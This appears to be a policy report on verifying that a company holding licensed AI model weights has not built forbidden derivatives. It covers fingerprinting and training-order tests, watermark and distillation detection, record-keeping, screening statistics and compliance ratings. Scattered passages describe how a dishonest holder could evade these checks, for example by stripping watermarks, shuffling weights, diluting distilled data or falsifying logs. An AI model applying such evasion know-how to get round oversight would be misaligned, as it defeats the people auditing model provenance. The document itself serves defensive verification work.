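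The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but testing many passages can make it detectable. With n passages and a small correlation r, the z-score is about r × √n, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages gives a z-score of 10.

The researchers tested 41 models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights, using between 100,000 and 5 million passages of 64 tokens for each. In 38 cases the odds of coincidence were below one in 10,000, often by many orders of magnitude. The other three were among the smallest models and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also correctly found no link between the two Pythia models that the agreement test had wrongly linked.

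The exporter could also use the method to tell whether a model was built from the licensed model or only from its open ancestor. In the earlier example of the open model C, the exporter could test only for the order of the data in the later training that turned C into the licensed model. A model that the Operator built legitimately from C would show no trace of that order, because each phase of training has its own random order. This follows from how the test works, but nobody appears to have tried it for this purpose.

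The main objections are practical. Exporters may not want to reveal their training data, and every query shows the suspect model's owner a snippet of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using a portion the developer is willing to disclose, such as the relative order of its Wikipedia articles. The exporter should also deposit a digest of the complete training order with the authority before export. Otherwise a dishonest exporter could measure the suspect model first, then invent an order that fits the results.

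The number of queries is another difficulty. The researchers estimated that a test using 8 million passages of 8 tokens would cost $179 at the May 2025 price of a small OpenAI model. Their scheme would need 56 million short requests for this, which a modest third-party service would notice. If the service hides probabilities, the tester can check whether the suspect model's next token matches the real one. With 3 million passages, this gave odds of about one in 6,000 for an OLMo model with one try at each passage, and about one in 1.8 million with four.

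Sometimes the tester can't send queries and has only text that the suspect published. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare how probable that text is under the original model and under copies whose last stretch of training used the same data in a different order. They could try this on a 7-billion-weight OLMo model because its developers had already trained such copies. With 640 tokens of text, the median odds were about one in 700, but they varied widely between samples. In smaller experiments, the method stopped working once the suspect's fine-tuning reached about 1 per cent of the original training. Retraining part of a trillion-weight model several times for one investigation would also be very expensive.

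The table lists the five tests in order of how much they require of the suspect's service, starting with the least. The results come from different sets of models, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Test | What the suspect's service must provide | What else the tester needs | Queries to each suspect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Short text answers | The licensed model's answer probabilities | 160, plus up to 600 to choose a wording | 88% of related pairs caught with 1% false alarms |
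| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | First token of each reply, ideally without chat formatting | Well-chosen comparison models | 500 to 3,000 | 80–90% of derived models found, 90–95% of accusations correct |
| Provenance set (Qiu and colleagues) | First token, or whole replies | A pool of possible ancestors | 100,000 by default | Right answer in over 95% of cases on one set |
| Word preferences (Hu and colleagues) | First token, repeatedly, or token probabilities | The licensed weights, to build the prompts | 30,000, or 300 with probabilities | 87–96% of fine-tuned versions caught from text, at most 1.5% false alarms |
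| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or text with more queries | The exporter's ordered training record | 100,000 to 5 million passages | 38 of 41 fine-tuned models linked at odds longer than one in 10,000 |

### When the model or the service changes

Fine-tuning does little to weaken any of these tests unless it is extensive. The training-order test holds up best. Kuditipudi and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model at 70,000 training steps and looked for traces of its early training order after another 70,000. The traces were still there, and the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁶. The Operator's licence caps further training at 25 per cent of the original operations, so a model that exceeded the cap several times over might still be traceable. The traces were weaker in smaller models, which suggests that the method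 could work better at the Operator's scale.

Quantised versions are somewhat harder to identify. Hu and colleagues identified between 81 and 98 per cent of them from text alone, depending on the base model. Using token probabilities narrowed the range to between 88 and 96 per cent. The test works nearly as well when a service reveals probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens as when it reveals them for all tokens.

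There is less evidence on merges. Hu and colleagues detected 64 of 70 merged versions of Llama-3-8B from Hugging Face. Merges that work well usually combine closely related models, so this result may not hold for a merge in which the licensed model has only a small share. Stemma's related pairs also included merges, but its single reported score covers all kinds of change.

Standing instructions are the change a tester is most likely to meet, since nearly every commercial service has them. Zhang and colleagues ran seven chat models in 11 altered set-ups each. Some set-ups had new standing instructions, including one that told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning, added retrieved documents to the question, or changed how randomly the model picked its words. Stemma caught 94 per cent of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The agreement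 test caught 23 per cent, and the reduced version of Hu's test caught none.

Some services filter out prompts that look like attempts to manipulate the model, and Hu's strings of odd tokens can look like that. Hu and colleagues tried two filters, one of which let through 95 per cent of their prompts and the other 81 per cent. The remaining prompts were enough to identify at least 92 per cent of fine-tuned versions. A filter written by somebody who knew about the test might block many more. A multiple-choice question about history would be harder to filter without also blocking customers' ordinary questions.

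### A holder that knows it will be tested

Most of these results assume a provider that doesn't adapt to the test. Nikolić and colleagues do not study deliberate evasion. Zhang and colleagues allow the provider to know how Stemma works but not which questions the tester will ask, and they assume that nobody alters the model or the service to evade the test. This is reasonable for a company that doesn't know it is under suspicion, but the Operator would have signed a licence naming the tests and would have months to prepare. In published experiments, deliberate removal has weakened some fingerprints that survived ordinary changes.

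A strong match is therefore credible evidence, because a holder hiding a derivative would try to avoid one. If there is no match, the authority has learned little, so it should not accept tests of the outputs of the Operator's 40 other models as a substitute for testing their weights. Otherwise the Operator could refuse access to the weights, pass the easier test and keep its licence.

The authority can still make it harder for a holder to prepare. Stemma's questions come from a public collection, and its developers suggest mixing sources or writing questions privately. The exporter could prepare many sets of questions before shipping the weights, and the tester could use each set once, sending them from ordinary customer accounts over several weeks. The training-order test doesn't need secret questions to keep false alarms rare. But the 41 models in that study were ordinary research and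 community models, so the results don't show how often the test would catch a holder trying to evade it.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement, even when the provider is unsuspecting. They recommend considering it alongside licensing and development records. If a third party has signed no licence, the authority may have no right to see these records and may be able to obtain them only through a court order or with the host government's help.

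### Matching a service to a declared model

Every test in this section examines whichever model answers. The Operator could declare a harmless model and run a forbidden one under the same name, or get the name wrong by mistake. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, documented as trained on the collection without duplicates, showed a strong link to the other training order and none to the documented one. Researchers had been using the model widely, apparently under the wrong description.

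If inspectors can open the declared file, they can check the service against it. They first confirm that the file's hash matches the Operator's list. They then run the file on an isolated machine, using the standing instructions and settings the Operator says the service uses. Finally, they send the same prompts to this copy and to the public service, which they use through an ordinary account.

The replies have to be compared statistically rather than word for word, because services usually pick their words partly at random and the same model can behave slightly differently on different hardware. Zhang and colleagues got slightly different scores from two runs of their test with identical settings and attributed the difference to both causes. They mention two recent methods for auditing services, one based on how outputs rank and the other on how stable a model's answers are near the limits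 of its knowledge.

In a ranking check on the Operator, the tester could collect one reply from the service and 99 from the declared file for each of 200 prompts, then rank all 100 by the probability the declared model assigns to them. If the service is running that file with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. About 20 of the 200 replies should therefore fall in the lowest tenth, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If 45 fall there, the z-score is 5.9, which indicates that the service is using a different model or different settings.

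A mismatch between the service's outputs and those of the licensed model may have an innocent cause. The Operator might have compressed the model to save memory, updated it or changed its standing instructions. The licence allows some of these changes if the Operator registers them, so the tester should begin by asking for the hash of the file the service is currently running.

Inspectors could also prepare for a time when they no longer have access. During a visit, they could run a few thousand prompts through each declared model and take away only the answers, if the licence's annex allows it. The authority could then query the services from abroad at any time and look for changes in the answers. The prompts would have to stay encrypted during the visit, or the Operator could prepare for them.

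A third party won't have filed a list, but it may claim publicly that its service runs a particular open model. The tester can download that model and make the same comparison. A mismatch would justify the larger effort of a lineage test, though it wouldn't show that the company is using the licensed weights, since it might be using another model.

The tester should also send the same prompts to the Operator from an official account and an ordinary one, and repeat this on different days in case the Operator is testing a new version on some customers. A lasting difference between the accounts would be more serious than an outdated entry on the list, because there are few honest reasons to give inspectors a different model from everyone else.

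## Testing for models trained on the licensed model's outputs

Suppose the Operator has the licensed model answer a few thousand hard questions overnight, saves the answers, and trains one of its 40 other models on them. The licence forbids this, whether or not the result legally counts as a derivative. Inspectors are less likely to prove this breach than any other. The new model contains none of the licensed weights, so comparing weights will find nothing, and the starting file will correctly show that the new model did not begin as the licensed one.

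The Operator runs the model on its own machines, so the exporter sees none of the traffic, whereas a hosted service would give it a log of every question. The Operator's copy writes a million replies a day, and a tiny fraction of them could be enough to improve another model. In one experiment described below, a small Google model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 38 to 53 per cent after training on about 1,000 answers from a larger model.

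### Marked text

The most reliable tests need the source model (the teacher) to mark its text as it writes. A language model picks many of its words partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now replaces the random number behind these choices with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on marked text (the student) picks up a faint version of the pattern. Detecting training on unmarked text proved difficult under realistic conditions.

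In an older type of mark, the key divides the vocabulary in half after every few words, and the teacher favours the "green" half. An unrelated model should choose green words half the time. If a suspect chooses them with frequency g over n different contexts, the probability of this happening by chance is at most

exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts and 52 per cent green words, the probability bound is about one in 3,000. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improved on this method by favouring the green words that a small stand-in model would be most likely to learn. At the same quality of output, this lowered the bound from 0.09 to 0.01 in a mathematics test. Stronger marks reduce output quality. In the paper's tests on partly marked training data, the marks were strong enough that the teacher solved just 52 per cent of the school mathematics problems,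 and the signal still faded as the marked share fell.

The largest study of distillation so far, *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), uses watermarks that don't change the teacher's word probabilities. It trained 1,200 students of 24 designs, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, on 1,900 watermarked mathematics answers each, then tested each student in four steps.

1. They sent it 1,900 new mathematics questions and kept the first 512 tokens of each answer.
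2. They calculated how the weights of a small, independent model would have to shift to make those answers more likely.
3. They did the same for answers that the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
4. They removed the shifts that ordinary models have in common, then ranked the 1,000 keys by how well the remaining shift matched the student's.

An unrelated model would rank the real key first only one time in 1,000, which is strict enough for testing 40 models. At that threshold, the test caught 79 per cent of students when each mark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The best earlier test caught 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn the mathematics, so those misses matter less to an exporter.

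The result depends heavily on how much of the training data came from the teacher. In the harder setting, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the answers carried the mark. It caught over 90 per cent of students once three-quarters of the answers did. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a detectable signal in all four models tested when only 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning text was marked, but it used a 5 per cent threshold, which is far too loose for testing 40 models. An Operator that took a tenth of its training answers from the licensed model would probably escape any test strict enough to be useful.

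The tester also has to guess which subject the student model was trained on. When Chang and colleagues questioned students trained on mathematics about code, they caught 5 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and with ordinary chat they caught 1 per cent. Further training also hides the trace, and after the students had trained on general reasoning text, the test again caught 1 per cent. An older test that used the students' weights and the original training answers still caught 82 per cent of them, which is a strong reason to make the Operator keep its training data.

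A more basic problem with marks is that an Operator running its own copy could leave them out, because the program that picks the words adds them and they aren't part of the weights. The exporter could prevent this by releasing the weights only to approved software on secure hardware, with the marking key inside. Each holder would need its own key, because a mark that doesn't identify the customer, like Anthropic's, could show that text came from the model but not whose copy produced it. Anthropic also notes that marks are sparser in code and factual passages, where there are fewer free choices of words. Marks would therefore help least with a licence concerned with a model's programming ability.

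Copy marks in the licensed model's weights won't reliably identify models trained on its outputs. Such a model would learn the marks only if its training data happened to contain the secret prompts.

According to *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a model's mark can also pass to a student that learns only from the scores the model gives and never sees its text. The licence's ban should therefore name scores and rankings as well as replies, since developers often use one model to grade another's work.

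### Resemblance without marks

Some tests look for signs that a student has learned to predict the teacher's writing unusually well. The raw measurement is misleading, because some teachers write text that every model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself:

score = (earlier version's average surprise at the teacher's text) − (suspect's average surprise)

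The candidate teacher with the highest score is the likely source. With four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students the team had trained. In a smaller trial, it worked after just 32 training examples. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it.

Identifying a model's teacher is much easier than determining whether it had one. When the true teacher was missing from half the cases, the method was right 83 per cent of the time for new students of familiar teachers but only 61 per cent of the time for students of unfamiliar teachers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning, a stricter version of the test detected one student in seven.

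An inspector at the Operator would have some advantages. The licence requires the Operator to keep the starting file of every training run, which is the earlier version that the method needs. The exporter could also calibrate the threshold by training small students on the licensed model's outputs. Finally, the Operator would probably train on the licensed model's reasoning, which would leave a stronger trace than final answers alone. Hosted services often hide the reasoning, but a company with the weights can read all of it. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never named the right teacher.

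Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, built a test with a known false-alarm rate. They trained 50 comparison models on a teacher's worked answers to 500 questions and 50 more on reference answers from elsewhere, then measured which group a suspect model resembled. Single questions barely separated the groups, but combining the evidence from all 500 separated them perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Suspect models trained on paraphrased answers were closer to the second group, though the test still flagged them in a smaller trial.

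The rate can't go below one divided by the number of independent comparison models plus one. The rate of one in 800 required for 40 models would therefore take 799 comparison models, which is feasible for a suspect with 3 billion weights but not for one with a trillion. Chen and Du also tried the test on only two pairings of teacher and student, the main one with models of 7 and 3 billion weights. The test assumes that the tester knows which questions the suspect trained on. The exporter's logs might supply these at a hosted service, but at the Operator only the Operator's records could.

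Odd habits in a model's writing can also be a clue to its teacher. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual typographic characters more than most models do, and Rawat and colleagues found that this carried over to four students of o1. But three Gemma models included as controls also showed a smaller, statistically significant effect. The Stemma test looks for shared wrong answers, but it was designed to detect inherited weights. A student built on another model keeps many of that model's mistakes, so it might not share enough of the teacher's mistakes for the test to work.

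### Innocent ways to resemble the licensed model

Public text already contains a great deal of writing by AI models, and *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train on collections partly written by language models. An honest company's model can therefore pick up another model's habits even if the company never queried that model.

Developers also reuse each other's synthetic data, often without knowing where it came from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the published documentation behind four open model releases and confirmed 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains up to eight steps long. One research model, DR Tulu, was trained partly on data that traced back through another tool to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some developers hadn't known about some of the links. Alibaba's Qwen models had directly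 shaped the training of 167 other models and datasets, and GPT-4 had shaped 65. The real numbers are probably higher because the study used only public documents.

Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model as the most likely teachers. OpenAI might have trained on their outputs, but both models might have learned from OpenAI's o1, and there was no suitable earlier version for comparison. The team drew no firm conclusion.

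The exporter's own products make tests of the Operator's models hardest to interpret. If the exporter sells the licensed model through a hosted service, its customers will publish some of the replies, and an older model by the same exporter may write in much the same way. A test could correctly find that one of the Operator's models had learned from the licensed model without showing that the Operator had used its own copy. Only records, or a mark with the Operator's own key, could show that.

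### The September 2026 advisory

Governments and laboratories have relied heavily on evidence from accounts and traffic when accusing companies of distillation. In April 2026 a White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

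The most detailed accusation came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide customer details, switched routes when blocked, and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies advised American laboratories to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at full capacity,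 and related activity across several providers.

This kind of evidence can show who asked for what, which a test of the finished model can't. It doesn't by itself show what a company trained on the answers, and some of the details are doubtful. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. The list can't be right as written, though it may mix in later work.

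Tests of finished models provide only modest evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. Rawat and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 showed o1's typographic habit much more strongly than the student models they had trained on o1's outputs. They called such results preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI, which had accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique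 is common. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Nvidia's Nemotron models used data from Qwen and DeepSeek models. But the agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to hidden access and broken terms of use, which the technique's popularity doesn't excuse.

The agencies' methods would be much less useful against the Operator, which wouldn't need a proxy account to query a model on its own disks. Volume alone wouldn't help either. The Operator's ordinary customers receive about 750 million tokens a day, at 3 kilobytes a reply and roughly 4 bytes a token, so normal business would reach billions of tokens and millions of requests within a week.

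### Records as evidence

The licence should therefore make the Operator produce the records that a hosted service would have kept. It already requires the Operator to log the data sources for each training run, but a log entry reading "customer documents" proves little. The Operator should also keep the training data itself. A trillion tokens takes up only about 4 terabytes, a fifth of a 20-terabyte drive.

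| Record | What an inspector can check | How a dishonest holder could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of short passages from every reply | Whether training data contains the licensed model's text word for word | Paraphrase the text first |
| Tokens generated and tokens sent to customers | Whether the model wrote large batches that no customer requested | Save customers' replies instead |
| A sealed copy of each run's training data | Where the data came from, and whether it fits the finished model | Supply a false copy |
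| Usage by each customer | Whether a customer is collecting replies in bulk | Spread the requests over many accounts |

If the serving program recorded a 16-byte hash for every 200 characters, the hashes for a million replies a day would take up only about 240 megabytes, or 88 gigabytes a year. An inspector could run a program over the training data that hashes the 200 characters starting at each position and looks for matches. The authority would never have to read the customers' conversations. Some matches would be innocent, for instance if the licensed model had quoted a well-known text, so the inspector would look for many matches concentrated in one part of the data.

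The inspector can compare the records with the model. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model tends to predict its words with near certainty when answering questions from its training set. If one of the Operator's models did this on questions that the licensed copy had answered in bulk but the declared data omitted, the inspector would have good reason to suspect a false copy. The evidence comes from small samples, and nobody has tried the method in an inspection. If the replies carried a mark, the inspector could also use the sealed data to run the kind of test that still detected 82 per cent of student models after further training.

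The Operator's customers could also distil the model. The agencies' advice applies directly to this case because the Operator would be running a hosted service. The licence could therefore require the Operator to watch for bulk collection of the model's outputs and report it to the exporter.

A holder can avoid all of these records by running an unregistered copy on a hidden machine. But if it uses its registered copy, then to hide such training it would have to falsify the reply hashes, token counts, training data and computing logs so that they all agreed, months before it knew which model an inspector would choose. That is much harder than diluting the licensed model's answers until a test of the finished model misses them. If the exporter can negotiate for only the records or the test, it should ask for the records.

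## Choosing what to test, rating the result and acting on it

An inspector who can open the Operator's files still has to decide how many of the 40 other models to test. Suppose two of them are forbidden merges of the licensed copy, and the test detects each with probability 0.9. The inspector has time to test ten models and picks them at random.

If a holder lists N models, D of them forbidden, and the inspector tests n, the chance that the sample contains exactly k forbidden models is

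P(k) = (D choose k) × (N − D choose n − k) / (N choose n)

A test that catches each forbidden model with probability s then finds at least one of them with probability

1 − Σ P(k) × (1 − s)ᵏ

For the Operator, the sample of ten contains neither merge 55.8 per cent of the time, one of them 38.5 per cent and both 5.8 per cent. The chance of finding nothing is 0.558 + 0.385 × 0.1 + 0.058 × 0.01, or about 0.60, so the inspector catches the Operator about 40 per cent of the time. Testing 20 models raises this to 70 per cent, and testing 30 raises it to 90 per cent. If the inspector tests all 40, the chance is 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure assumes that the test's misses on the two merges are independent. If the Operator made both merges the same way, a test that misses one might also miss the other, and the true figure would then be nearer 90 per cent.

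Testing everything also gives the test more chances to be wrong about the 38 innocent models. If it wrongly flags each with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)³⁸

which is about 32 per cent for f = 1 per cent and about 4 per cent for f = 0.1 per cent.

If the test produces a p-value for each model (the chance of so strong a match if the model were unrelated), the authority can limit false alarms with the Holm–Bonferroni method. Nikolić and colleagues use it to compare one suspect with several control models, and it would work equally well across the Operator's list. The tester sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, then flags the first model if its p-value is below 0.05/40, the next if its p-value is below 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The chance of wrongly flagging even one model is then at most 5 per cent, however many of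 the 40 were not derived from the licensed one. This limit holds only if the p-values are sound, and they won't be if a model not derived from the licensed one resembles it for some reason the test ignores, such as a common ancestor.

### Screening first, then comparing weights

A tester can send questions to many models with few resources, but comparing weights takes servers, staff and the holder's cooperation. Qiu and colleagues say provenance tools usually serve as a preliminary screen before verification that takes more resources, such as checking by experts. *SELF* similarly treats tests of outputs as grounds for suspicion and reserves proof for a forensic stage, in which a trusted verifier has temporary access to both models' weights.

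*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives some encouraging evidence about the screening stage. The team ran Nikolić's agreement test on 176 open models from 16 families. The test caught 146 of the 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons with unrelated models. The unrelated comparisons were fairly easy, though, because the team paired each derived model with the original models of the other 15 families. An honest model that the Operator had built from one of the exporter's open models would be much harder to clear.

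To illustrate the combined effect of the two stages, suppose the output test catches 90 per cent of forbidden models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones, while the weight comparison catches 99 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent. Assume also that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Chance of finding at least one of the 2 forbidden models | Chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 38 innocent models | Models whose weights the tester has to compare |
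|---|---|---|---|
| Output test alone | 99% | 32% | 0 |
| Weight comparison alone | 99.99% | 4% | 40 |
| Output test, then weights of the flagged models | 98.8% | 0.04% | About 2 |

The combined procedure lowers the detection rate by about one percentage point, but it almost eliminates chance accusations. It also leaves about 38 of the Operator's models unopened, which matters a good deal to a company guarding its trade secrets.

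Following the output test with a weight comparison also reduces false alarms, which would otherwise be common because most models are probably permitted. If only one in 1,000 models that licence holders declare is forbidden, a flag from the output test alone is correct about 8 per cent of the time. If the weight comparison also flags the model, the chance that it is forbidden rises to about 99 per cent.

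The independence assumption is the weak point, because a common ancestor would cause the same error in both tests. The 0.04 per cent figure therefore covers only chance errors. The Operator could also prepare for the output test by adjusting its two merges. If the test then detected each merge only 30 per cent of the time, the combined procedure would detect at least one of them only about half the time.

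An inspector should never clear a model on the basis of its outputs alone. The MDIR comparison of embedding tables is quick enough to run on every file, and the output test is best done before the visit. Any model that either test flags should go through the full comparison.

### Models missing from the list

All of these figures assume that the Operator has declared its forbidden models. Suppose instead that it declares each of them only one time in five. The inspector tests every model on the list, and the chance of finding at least one forbidden model falls from 99 per cent to

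1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)² = 1 − 0.82² ≈ 33 per cent

If the inspector tests only ten models, it falls to about 9 per cent. A perfect test would raise the 33 per cent only to 36, whereas getting the Operator to declare forbidden models two times in five would raise it to 59. The authority should therefore put some of the effort it might spend on more accurate tests into finding models that aren't on the list.

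The inspector can compare the training that the Operator declares with what its machines could have done. If the Operator has 4,096 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, the chips could perform about 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations in a 30-day month. The inspector then subtracts the declared training runs and the computing used to serve customers, and asks about whatever is left.

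This would expose a large breach. If the licensed model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the licence's 25 per cent cap on further training is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the chips nearly six months at full capacity. The Operator couldn't easily hide a run of that size.

The margin of error would hide smaller breaches. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, or ten hours on all the chips. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token needs fewer operations. An error of 5 per cent in the month's accounts would hide three of these ten-hour runs. Merging two models takes almost no computing.

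Electricity bills are useful because they come from another company. If the Operator's logs show the chips busy for 60 per cent of the month, but the halls drew as much power as they would at 90 per cent, the logs omit about 885,000 chip-hours. The bills don't show whether the chips were training models or serving customers, and they don't cover machines that the Operator rents elsewhere. The Operator may already have some of the necessary figures, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, and the licence requirement behind it depends on how much computing those customers receive.

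The authority can also start from what the Operator sells. Staff can collect every model name in its price lists, documentation and customer announcements, and match each to an entry on the list. They can also run the output test on every public service, whether or not it has an entry. Suppose half of the undeclared forbidden models end up in a public service. Each forbidden model then has a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 54 per cent chance of detection, and the chance of finding at least one of the two is 79 per cent. This would be the best value of all the remedies, but it doesn't cover models that the Operator uses only internally or supplies privately to one customer.

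Tips from staff and customers may be the only way to find some derived models. The licence could require the Operator to tell its engineers how to contact the authority, so that an engineer worried about a merge could identify the file and the machine. Rivals will also send tips, some of them malicious, so tips should influence where inspectors look but not the rating.

### What a favorable rating can claim

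BIS gives a favorable rating for compliance with the whole licence, and no lineage test could establish that. An inspector could honestly write only that the check of the Operator found no breach among the 40 listed models examined on a given date. That sentence should appear next to the rating wherever a licensing officer might read the rating.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Operator has two forbidden models. If the check would catch them 99 per cent of the time, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If the Operator declares forbidden models only one time in five, the check catches them 33 per cent of the time, and a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 7 per cent. An official who approved a second licence because of a "favorable" rating with no further detail would then be relying on much weaker evidence than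 the rating suggests.

A favorable rating should also require the inspectors to have tested every listed model. If they ran out of time after ten, the authority should leave the check open and schedule another visit. It shouldn't rate the check unverified, since the delay would be the authority's own fault. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed* makes a similar distinction. It allows BIS to add a company to the Unverified List when BIS can't complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control.

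### When refused access means unverified

If the Operator refuses to let inspectors compare weights, the rating should be unverified, even if its public services pass every output test. The same applies if the Operator lets them compare 39 files but withholds one, because the withheld file is the most likely to matter.

One argument for rating a refusal unfavorable, as the State Department does in its checks on arms exports, is that the Operator would have promised access in its licence, so refusing would break a condition. But an unverified rating gives the Operator a clear way to regain good standing. Under the rule in the eCFR, BIS removes a company from the Unverified List once it has completed a check and established that the company is legitimate and reliable. The authority can record the broken condition separately and keep "unfavorable" for evidence of what the Operator did with the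 model. It should also make clear that the refusal can't continue indefinitely. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already listed preventing an end-use check, by denying access or giving false information, as a ground for adding a company to the Entity List.

Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS put a Chinese company, Small Leopard Electronics, on the Unverified List in 2023. BIS said the company was then repeatedly "dilatory and evasive" during a check, and in October 2024 it announced harsher restrictions on the company. BIS also connected the company to a supplier of an Iranian procurement network, so it is unclear whether the evasion alone would have led to the harsher restrictions.

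If the host government forbids the test, the rating should still be unverified, but the rule allows BIS to accept another way of establishing that a company is reliable. For the Operator, this could be a test by the host country's AI institute.

### When a match is enough for unfavorable

BIS needs only "indications of noncompliance" to give an unfavorable rating, and a single strong match would arguably meet that standard. But two models can match for innocent reasons, and an unfavorable rating leads to an investigation of the company. The authority should therefore ask whether the suspect model contains something that exists only in the licensed copy, such as the Operator's secret copy marks or the changes the exporter made when it trained its open model C into the licensed model L. Nobody could have obtained either from a public download. If the match involves only features that C shares,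 the tester needs more access before anyone rates the check.

The weight comparison should also produce a probability, so that the result doesn't depend on someone judging what score looks high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* calculates one by reordering the units in one model 999 times, in ways that leave its answers the same, and measuring how closely each shuffled copy resembles the other model. An unrelated model would be expected to match the original order no better than the shuffled ones. If the original order matches best, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 1,000, which is within the one-in-800 limit for 40 models. The test also confirmed that Mistral's leaked model, Miqu-70B, descended from Meta's Llama 2. A holder could defeat this version of the test by shuffling its own model first, so the tester would have to undo any reordering or use a version that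 aligns the units.

An exporter could also try to fake a match. *SELF* warns that HuRef, which multiplies weight matrices into a table of tokens, is vulnerable to this because an accuser can choose tokens that make two unrelated models look alike. The authority should therefore choose the tokens and test questions itself, before anyone sees the Operator's models.

Even a sound match doesn't show whether the Operator's model S came from L or whether both came from C. Li and colleagues propose a test that uses a third relative, which they call a witness. Fine-tuning tends to move each child of a model in its own direction, so the changes from a parent to two of its children have a cosine similarity close to 0. The changes from one child to its parent and to the other child point in a similar direction, because both include undoing the first child's training. If both children moved equally far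 from the parent and in unrelated directions, this second similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In real language models, the similarity averaged 0.02 when measured from parents and 0.55 when measured from children.

With one witness, this rule identified the parent in 95 per cent of parent–child pairs. Telling a parent and child from two siblings, which is the question at the Operator, was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on each kind of pair) of 82 per cent. That is too low to justify a rating without other evidence. The witness would also have to descend from C but not from L. If the exporter used a fine-tuned version of L as the witness, the geometry would produce the parent–child pattern even when the Operator had honestly started from C. Li and colleagues didn't test models that their owners had tampered with.

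Checking the file that the training run started from would settle most such cases. If S began as C, the Operator has kept a file that matches the public download. The licence should also require the Operator to file a list of its models' hashes before the exporter sends the weights, because a model already on that list can't have come from the licensed copy.

| What the check produced | Rating | What the inspector still needs |
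|---|---|---|
| No match in any listed model, and every hash agrees with the list | Favorable, with its scope stated | Nothing |
| A match in a model listed as a permitted fine-tuned version | Favorable if the records support it | Customer records and computing totals |
| An output match, but the Operator refuses access to the weights | Unverified | The file |
| An output match, but no link in the weights | Unverified until the inspector sees the records | Training data, in case of distillation |
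| A weight match that a common ancestor could explain | Unverified until the inspector sees the records | The starting file and the ancestor's weights |
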